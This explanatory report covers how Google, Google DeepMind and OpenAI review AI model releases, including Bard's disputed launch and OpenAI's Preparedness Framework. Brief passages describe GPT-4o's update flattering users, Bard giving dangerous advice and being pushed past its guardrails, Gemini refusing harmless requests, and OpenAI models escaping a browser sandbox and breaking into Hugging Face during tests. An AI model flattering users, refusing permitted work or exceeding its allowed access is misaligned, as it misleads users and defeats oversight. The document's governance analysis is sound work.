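Google had a working chatbot years before it released one. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began a side project called Meena, a chatbot meant to imitate human conversation more closely than earlier ones. His team published a paper about Meena in 2020 and wanted to release the chatbot, if only in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020, said they thought it fell short of the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI Principles. His account appears in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article.

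De Freitas kept working on the chatbot with Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar programs. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. The two men asked Google to let outside researchers use it, to offer a public demonstration and to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives did not let the public try it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked both men to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character Technologies.

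Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the plan when his conclusions caused controversy among staff. Google said his concerns had no merit and fired him after he published his conversations with the chatbot.

The executives had commercial reasons for this caution as well as ethical ones. Current and former employees said executives feared that a public demonstration could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Microsoft's experience with its chatbot Tay had also worried some staff. Google itself said that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day, and that it had to be more careful than a small startup. Because the reviewers and the business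 side mostly wanted the same thing, the long delay is weak evidence that reviewers could hold back a product that executives wanted to launch.

### The council meeting and the green lane

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google's executives saw it as a threat to their search business. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that four employees of Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing for a meeting of executives on product safety. On a Friday in December, Walker told them the agenda had changed and they would need new slides. Pichai wanted a set of AI products ready immediately, and Walker had to persuade the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) to give up their usual caution.

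The ATRC met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to a slide presentation described in a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Jen Gennai, the head of the Responsible Innovation team, attended what was probably the same meeting and told her staff about it. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 Times article, quotes a recording of her account. She described "Kent talking at the A.T.R.C. execs" and telling them that AI products were the company's priority. He asked about their concerns, then added, "Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

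A chief executive is entitled to set priorities, and Walker did ask for objections. But Walker was reportedly on the council himself, so he would also judge the products he was telling the other members to speed up.

The slides also described a fast track for reviews, called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Google would also find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) called the green lane a proposal, while the Khaleej Times article said Google had established it. It is unclear whether Bard, the chatbot Google built partly on LaMDA's technology, went through it.

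Google had good reasons to speed up the reviews. A former employee later told Fox Business that teams submitted cases through an online form with no alerts and usually no deadline, so a case could wait while its reviewer was away. Nemade, whose chatbot Google had held back, said he saw "some positive changes" from the rush. Accepting more risk, unlike speeding up reviews, changes which products pass. For a planned demonstration of chatbot search, the slides listed accuracy and safety as priorities. For other products, Google set a lower standard and would try to curb problems such as hateful or dangerous content rather than prevent them.

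In December, about three months before the review team assessed Bard, its head, Gennai, told her staff that they might have to compromise. Google scores products on several measures of readiness for release, and she said that child safety still required 100%. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Outsiders don't know how Google calculated the scores, so they cannot tell how much bias an 80% product would show.

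Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents. Some of the workers said Google had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. In January the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, in company-wide layoffs. Reviewers who objected to Bard two months later therefore had reason to worry about their jobs.

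### What employees found when they tested Bard

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. In a demonstration video, Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell 8%, the Arizona Daily Star reported. That month an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted each other or were badly wrong about simple facts.

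Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before its release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly received advice that would have led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. These reactions show that staff had reported dangerous answers before the launch, but we can't use them to estimate how often Bard was wrong, because they are individual comments from screenshots that someone chose to leak.

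Google told employees that Bard was a companion, not a search engine. Fortune (2023) quotes a speaker at a staff meeting in early March who admitted, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search." This was a problem for any plan to manage the risk by describing Bard as something else, because a user who asked about diving might still believe the answer.

### The changed risk assessment

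In March two members of Gennai's team submitted an evaluation of Bard that recommended blocking its release. They believed that the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that she overruled an evaluation that found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google released Bard to some users on March 21.

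Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration." She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

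Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. By this account, the objections led to a smaller launch. But employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided by December that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". If the employees are right, Google had chosen the label well before the two reviewers wrote their evaluation.

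In her two reported replies, Gennai does not deny removing the recommendation. She disputes that she played down the risks, but she and her critics could both be partly right, because someone can list more risks while describing each as less serious. The Times and Bloomberg may have relied on some of the same people, so their reports may not be independent confirmations.

### A manager's judgment or a failed review

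Gennai had the standing to disagree with her staff because she had helped write the AI Principles they were applying, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. A director who finds a mistake in an assessment should correct it before executives rely on it, and she may have known about planned safeguards that the reviewers had not considered. Some employees also believed that Google had checked its new products sufficiently and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

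One of her critics lends some support to her claim that she corrected mistakes. In early 2024 an anonymous former employee repeated the allegation in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* and rejected her defense that demos did not normally go through the same review steps. The former employee also said that many of Google's reviewers had no technical background and did not understand the systems they were judging. If this was true of the two people who assessed Bard, their director had good reason to revise their work. Google replied that these were old claims from one former employee and did not accurately represent how it launched AI products.

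Gennai could have corrected the analysis without removing the recommendation, however. She could have added a note explaining why she disagreed and let the executives choose. They might well have launched Bard anyway, but they would have known that the two people who had examined it most closely for her team advised against it. Whether the process was fair therefore depends largely on whether the executives learned of that advice in some other way, such as from Gennai in person. It is unclear from the published accounts whether they did, and neither version of the assessment appears to be public.

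Her argument that reviewers should not advise on experiments is also hard to reconcile with the ATRC's 2021 ruling on language models, which required a full review that could end in refusal before any launch. The council could have relaxed that rule for Bard, though Google has not said that it did. Google may also have followed the rule loosely, since two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud.

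The senior leaders who approved the launch were probably the ATRC, because Gennai's description of them closely matches Google's description of the council. If so, Bard went to the right body, but that body had received Walker's instruction three months earlier. Fox Business reported that Walker also oversaw the compliance office that Gennai's team had joined. Her reporting line would then have led to the executive responsible for carrying out Pichai's plan, which would have given her a reason to avoid a fight over Bard, whether or not it influenced her.

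On the available evidence, this was an override, whether or not Gennai acted in good faith. If her critics are right, the process failed between the reviewers and the executives, where one manager could remove an objection before the council saw it.

### After the launch

Google set limits on Bard from the start. Google's *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress* mentions a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, which Microsoft had added to Bing only after launch. Google also tested for situations where users might mistake Bard for a person, and restricted its claims to be human. This addressed one danger Gennai's team had identified, that users would become emotionally attached to chatbots. Neither measure would stop Bard from giving a false answer to a single question.

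About two weeks after Bard's launch, Prakash (2023) reported in *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* that a research group had got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics. The group was deliberately trying to get past the safeguards, so an ordinary user would have seen far less of it. Still, a company that releases a chatbot to the public has to expect some users to do the same. Later in April, according to Fortune (2023), Pichai said that AI "can be very harmful" if people deploy it improperly, and that "we don't have all the answers there yet".

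These failures support the reviewers' view that Bard was inaccurate, but they don't prove that Google should have delayed the launch. The reviewers had also called Bard's statements dangerous, but none of these reports describes anyone hurt by following its advice. The limited release may have kept the harm small, as Google intended, or users may have known not to trust a chatbot about landing a plane. Google also argues that reviewers should weigh the risks of not launching a product. Some employees made a practical version of this argument, saying that public feedback would improve the technology faster than more internal work.

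The pressure to move quickly continued after the release. Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and finish within a day.

Google renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024 (Liedtke, 2024) and within weeks had to switch off its ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business blamed shortcuts like those taken with Bard. That is possible, since Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but the faults he described came partly from an attempt to make the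 product fairer and safer, and were very different from the false and dangerous statements the two reviewers had warned about a year earlier.

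## Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

A council inside Google DeepMind handled the ethical review of Google's Gemini models, rather than the team that had assessed Bard, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a Wired story about the breakup of the Responsible Innovation team. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging its Google Brain research group with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. DeepMind had run its own reviews for years before the merger.

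### From review committee to council

In 2022 DeepMind called its review body the Institutional Review Committee. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues wrote in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) that it met every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists and safety experts.

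Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written for the British government, describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that had met regularly for more than five years. The council must therefore have started by 2018, well before the 2022 account of the committee, so it is almost certainly the same body as the committee under a new name.

The membership may have changed too. In 2022 DeepMind emphasized the committee's specialists, while in 2023 it described a rotating group of senior leaders representing different teams and functions. Senior leaders can get a research team to accept a condition more easily than an ethicist can, but they are also more likely to be responsible for the model under review.

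*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) identified the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, then its senior director of responsibility. King has since become a vice president.

### What the council can decide

Before the council sees a new or updated model, a Responsible Development and Innovation team works with researchers to find out whether it poses ethical or safety risks. If it might, they write an Ethics and Safety Assessment that covers the model's benefits, possible harms and planned safeguards, and they update it as development continues. Leading models also go through a set of tests. In 2023, the tests already in use for language models measured harmful content and fairness, and the laboratory was still developing tests for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons.

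The council uses this evidence to recommend whether development or deployment should go ahead, and on what conditions. Its decisions therefore seem advisory, whereas product teams had to follow the rulings of Google's ATRC. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published who receives the recommendations or how often they are rejected.

The council can also prompt researchers to develop new safeguards. Google DeepMind gives the example of SynthID, a tool that marks AI-generated images so that software can identify them. It is unclear whether the council asked for the tool or encouraged a project already under way.

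According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Its reviews could include the disputed Pentagon agreement, which allows the use of Gemini for any lawful government purpose.

### The AGI Safety Council and the Frontier Safety Framework

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads a separate AGI Safety Council. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. The council deals with extreme risks from such systems, including deliberate misuse and the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. It recommends safety measures and works with the Responsibility and Safety Council to evaluate AGI projects. In spring 2024 it was still working out its procedures. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *AGI Safety Manager* was for the first employee to support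 the council's operations, who would help define how it worked.

Both councils have a part in the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2024. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google (2025) told the OECD that its testers run "early warning" tests at intervals, with an alert threshold meant to warn them before a model reaches one of these levels.

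As a hypothetical example, if a score of 80 on a hacking test marked the critical level and models usually gained ten points between rounds of testing, an alert at 70 would give the company just enough time to prepare. If models gained twenty points between rounds, the company would have to lower the alert to 60 or test twice as often. Google says it may make both kinds of adjustment. The testers also give the model extra tools, because other people will probably build more capable systems around it.

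A model that reaches an alert threshold requires a response plan. Under the February 2025 version of the framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or a compliance council in Google's Trust and Safety department review and approve the plan. The councils can therefore do more than recommend, but the wording lets Google choose which body decides.

### The AlphaFold review

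The best-documented review concerns AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and finding it by experiment can take months or years. After AlphaFold's breakthrough in 2020, DeepMind had to decide how much of the system to share.

DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts about AlphaFold, in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that DeepMind began with a cautious view of the risk of accidental or deliberate harm. One fear about such a tool is that someone could use it to help make a more dangerous toxin. The experts persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because an attacker would still face many practical obstacles. Future systems would need their own assessments.

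The consultation also changed what DeepMind released. The company had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but experts convinced it to include them, with scores showing how far to trust each part of a predicted shape. Biologists can then check the low-scoring parts by another method. The experts also encouraged DeepMind to support research on neglected tropical diseases, which mostly affect poorer countries and attract too little funding.

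The committee endorsed a broad release. DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and opened a free database in 2021. In 2022, it expanded the database from about one million predicted structures to more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told TIME that the assessment had found that "the benefits far outweigh any risks" and that the company had made some adjustments.

TIME also described a study in which researchers at a drug discovery company found that small changes made their software propose toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaFold predicts the shapes of existing proteins and does not generate new molecules. But DeepMind could not have undone the release if its experts had been wrong. Other researchers have since reproduced and extended much of the work, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold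 team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

DeepMind clearly learned from experts who knew more than its own reviewers. The case is weaker evidence of the committee's ability to restrain the company, because DeepMind wanted scientists to use AlphaFold and the experts mostly advised it to be more open. The account also comes from DeepMind's own staff, including Ibrahim, who later co-chaired the council.

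Google DeepMind was more restrictive with some later biology models. In September 2023 it released AlphaMissense, which helps scientists study rare genetic diseases, but held back parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Its responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert assessed that decision, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*.

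AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, can predict how proteins interact with other molecules, including possible drugs. At first, Google DeepMind let scientists use it only through a website and did not publish the code. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Google DeepMind, 2024) draws on expert consultations and on how people were using the previous version, and concludes that the new model would help with problems such as pandemic preparedness.

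The ASBMB essay argues that biosecurity does not explain the restrictions well, since the laboratory had published the code for AlphaMissense. There was also a commercial reason to keep AlphaFold 3 closed. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that Hassabis also leads, uses this technology to develop drugs and would gain if its competitors could not. Because the restrictions served both biosecurity and commercial purposes, they are poor evidence of how much weight the company gave its safety reviewers.

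### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

Google faced much stronger competition over Gemini 2.5 Pro than it had over AlphaFold. It released the model on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone with a Gemini account could use it for free. But Google did not publish a model card until mid-April. The first version of the card was short, and critics complained that it contained too little information about dangerous capabilities.

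In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product management for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Google had also called Bard experimental two years earlier. The label is a weak reason for not publishing a card when the public can use the model, though it would be a reasonable one if only a few testers had access.

In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies had promised to be open about how they assessed severe risks and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by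 the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

This reply did not address the complaint about timing, since Google could have tested the model carefully and still taken weeks to publish the results. In Google's favor, the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing such information and allowed companies to withhold some of it. But a report published after millions of people have access to the model cannot help anyone outside the company object to the launch.

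The council may have reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro before March 25, so the late report does not show that the model bypassed it. In its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level, and that the company was putting a response plan in place. Under the framework, a body such as the Responsibility and Safety Council had to approve that plan. Google does not appear to have said which body did so, or whether it acted before the public got access to the model.

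By contrast, when Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3, in November 2025, it published a report explaining how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it considered the model safe to release. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research.

### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

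According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), which is also the source for the account of Gemini 3, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications built on those models go through central expert reviews and other launch forums. The AGI Futures Council makes recommendations to Google's management and Alphabet's board on long-term matters such as technical safety and international standards.

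Google's list of governance forums does not include the Responsibility and Safety Council, but Google DeepMind's website still described it in March 2026. The council probably continued to advise on difficult projects while the forum decided on launches.

| Body | Known members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Rotating senior leaders of Google DeepMind, with Ibrahim and King as co-chairs | Recommends whether work should go ahead and on what conditions |
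| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, who leads it | Recommends safety measures against extreme risks |
| Launch Review forum | Not published | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises management and the board on long-term questions |

The Launch Review forum has the most direct power over a new model because a release needs its approval. The report does not name the forum's members or explain whether a more senior executive can override a refusal. If the executives who run Gemini's development control the forum, they may only be approving their own model. A veto held by independent safety staff would be a much more serious check.

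The AGI Futures Council gives some of Alphabet's directors a regular way to discuss AI risks with management. That could help them ask better questions than directors who hear only from the chief executive. But the council advises on long-term subjects, so a director who sits on it would not necessarily hear about a dispute over next month's release.

### The new leadership and the transfer to global affairs

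On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu knows the review process, having co-written the account of the AlphaFold release. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the review councils in his message, and Pichai told employees that they had to "continue to move fast".

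Three engineers told Fortune that the laboratory was losing some of its independence (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A Google spokesperson replied that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. When Kavukcuoglu took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro had already missed three release deadlines. The engineers blamed the delay on Google's failure to prioritize coding abilities rather than on the reviewers.

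Relations with some staff were already poor. In May, a group of London employees had started a union drive in response to the Pentagon agreement and Google's earlier decision to drop its weapons pledge. They hoped to regain some influence over the company. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through a British conciliation service.

Later in August, Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the laboratory's AI responsibility team of about 90 people to global affairs, its lobbying and policy division. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit* (2026) credits the story to her and says she had seen the internal email announcing the change. DIGITIMES gave early September as the date. Most other coverage repeats the Journal's reporting, so it is not separate confirmation, but Google defended the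 reorganization in its reply to the newspaper and did not deny it.

The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that the employees feared losing their independence and their access to the work of Gemini's developers, without which they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

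The fear about access is well founded because the Frontier Safety Framework requires testers to find out what a model can do with the best tools available, and the developers usually know most about that. A tester who learns about a new technique late may run an outdated test and report that the model is further from a critical level than it is. Google could prevent this by guaranteeing the team early access to models and developers, but the published accounts of the move do not mention a guarantee.

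The effect on independence is harder to judge. The transfer takes the team out of a laboratory whose leaders are under pressure to release models, which could make it easier for the team to object. But global affairs has its own interests, including Google's reputation and relations with governments. Its president, Kent Walker, pressed the ATRC to speed up before Bard's launch.

Combining safety work with public policy is also not entirely new. Stanford University's short biography *Tom Lue* describes a Google DeepMind vice president who already oversaw its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. Google's Trust and Safety department was part of global affairs in early 2024. These arrangements give some support to Google's statement that it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" to strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products,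 but they do not address the employees' concern about their distance from Gemini's developers.

In July, before news of the transfer, King had given Axios a broader assurance that if a model was reaching a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching", according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. She said no model had reached that point. Her promise depends on accurate tests, and Google decided to move the team that runs some of the most important ones.

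The Responsibility and Safety Council still existed in March 2026, co-chaired by Ibrahim and King. Google does not appear to have said whether the council has met since the transfer or whether King moved to global affairs with the team.

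## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI is more explicit than Google DeepMind about who makes the final decision on a release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI set up the group in December 2023 under the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Microsoft says its joint reviews with OpenAI began about two years earlier.

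The second version of the framework, from April 2025, appears to be the latest. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it, and as of September 28 the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. When OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

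### How test results become a decision

The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

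Staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds they set beforehand. OpenAI originally gave this work to its Preparedness team. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, since a determined attacker may get around refusals. If the scores leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts.

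GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI assessed in the summer of 2026, needed both kinds of test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, the testers built a new benchmark from 20 recent flaws. While taking it, the model found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level in any category.

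The automated results go to the group in a Capabilities Report, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger protections or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

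The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of OpenAI directors, can review that decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, around the time it began training a new model, as ITPro reported. Sam Altman was one of the committee's first members but left that September, when the committee gained the power to delay launches.

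The framework does not require the committee to see a decision before OpenAI releases the model. A reversal after launch would still be useful for a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's servers, which the company can switch off, but it would do little about a model that people had already downloaded. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any case in which the committee delayed a release or the board reversed one.

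### Who sits on the group and what it can bind

The framework describes the members as OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company but does not name them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them "internal safety leaders". The company's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. An executive who finds a chair too cautious can therefore reject the group's advice and appoint someone else when the term ends.

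The leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without its participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot block a launch by taking too long over its review. This rule is reasonable in that it makes one identifiable person responsible for a release, but it also weakens the group when it needs more time, since executives who want to launch may stop waiting.

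The group has firmer authority over some earlier questions. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of severe harm could happen, and the tests depend on these descriptions. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Under this rule, the legal department's opinion could not have settled the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. This makes it harder to override the group quietly, because employees could find out that it had objected. OpenAI promises to explain its reasoning publicly for major releases, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

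### If a competitor takes more risk

The framework allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. For example, if a competitor released a model that could help a novice make a known toxin and whose filters were easy to evade, OpenAI could loosen its own safeguards against such requests. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the competitor had released such a model and conclude that loosening the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are.

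The reasoning behind the rule is that once a criminal can get the instructions from a competitor's model, a strict filter at OpenAI prevents little harm and still hinders legitimate biologists. This is true only if the two models are about equally useful to the criminal. ChatGPT has far more users than most of its competitors, and the competitor might repair its filters a month later. The rule also makes OpenAI's minimum standard depend on the least careful frontier company, although OpenAI says it must stay above that company to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

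OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such change. However, a competitor's release can influence the group without a formal change to OpenAI's requirements, because the group must consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If its members become a little more tolerant after a rival's launch, OpenAI has no formal change to announce.

### One week to test GPT-4o

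GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the framework's first big test. In July, The Washington Post, citing three anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the model. The testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. One of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

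A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favorable account. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem and in April had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was.

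OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its staff. She added that OpenAI had held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive versions of the model for several months. Early versions can differ from the one a company launches, so the last week of testing still mattered.

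OpenAI's fallback plan was to release an older model on the same day if the tests went badly. This is good evidence that the tests could have changed which model OpenAI released, and also evidence that OpenAI did not expect them to change the date. The plan was a sensible precaution if the older model was safe, but it did not allow for a delay if the results showed that more time was needed.

The schedule also affected the Safety Advisory Group, because the Preparedness team warned it that it would have limited time to analyze the results. Nobody quoted in the report said that the group objected or that OpenAI skipped a required review, so the launch did not override the group or bypass it. The group might have made the same recommendation with another month. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the system card that OpenAI published in August rated it medium risk overall, which was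 low enough for release under the rules of the time. The danger was that OpenAI would use the same schedule for a model that might not pass. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the Preparedness team member recalled.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's next well-documented failure also involved GPT-4o. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update that made ChatGPT much too eager to please, a behavior usually called sycophancy. The chatbot praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

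OpenAI had added a signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so the new signal partly offset an older one that had limited flattery. OpenAI's automated tests did not detect the problem because none of the tests used for launch decisions measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version.

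Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch said it felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI relied on the numbers instead of the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The testers had reported unease but had not asked OpenAI to stop the launch, so it would be too strong to call it an override. Their position was still weak, as is common in release review. A tester who says that something feels wrong may be unable to say what would count as proof, yet has to persuade people who are looking at favorable data.

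The Safety Advisory Group probably could not have helped, even if it had done its job perfectly, because it would have had no reason to review the update. The framework covers a small update only if it makes the model unexpectedly more capable, and this update made the model more agreeable. On April 15, less than two weeks before the launch, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework, saying other policies could deal with it.

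OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behavioral problems, including deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality issues, could now block a launch even when user trials went well, and testers' impressions could count as evidence. OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, add tests for flattery, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had said little about this one because it expected users to notice little change. The new rules directly addressed what had gone wrong, but OpenAI did not say who would decide if testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers again.

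### The first Critical model

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply an unfinished part of its framework. If a model reached the Critical level, the company was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

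On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. It was already dealing with a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

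OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls the company added in the meantime. One of them lets staff pause an activity, a power that the Safety Advisory Group lacks. When the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

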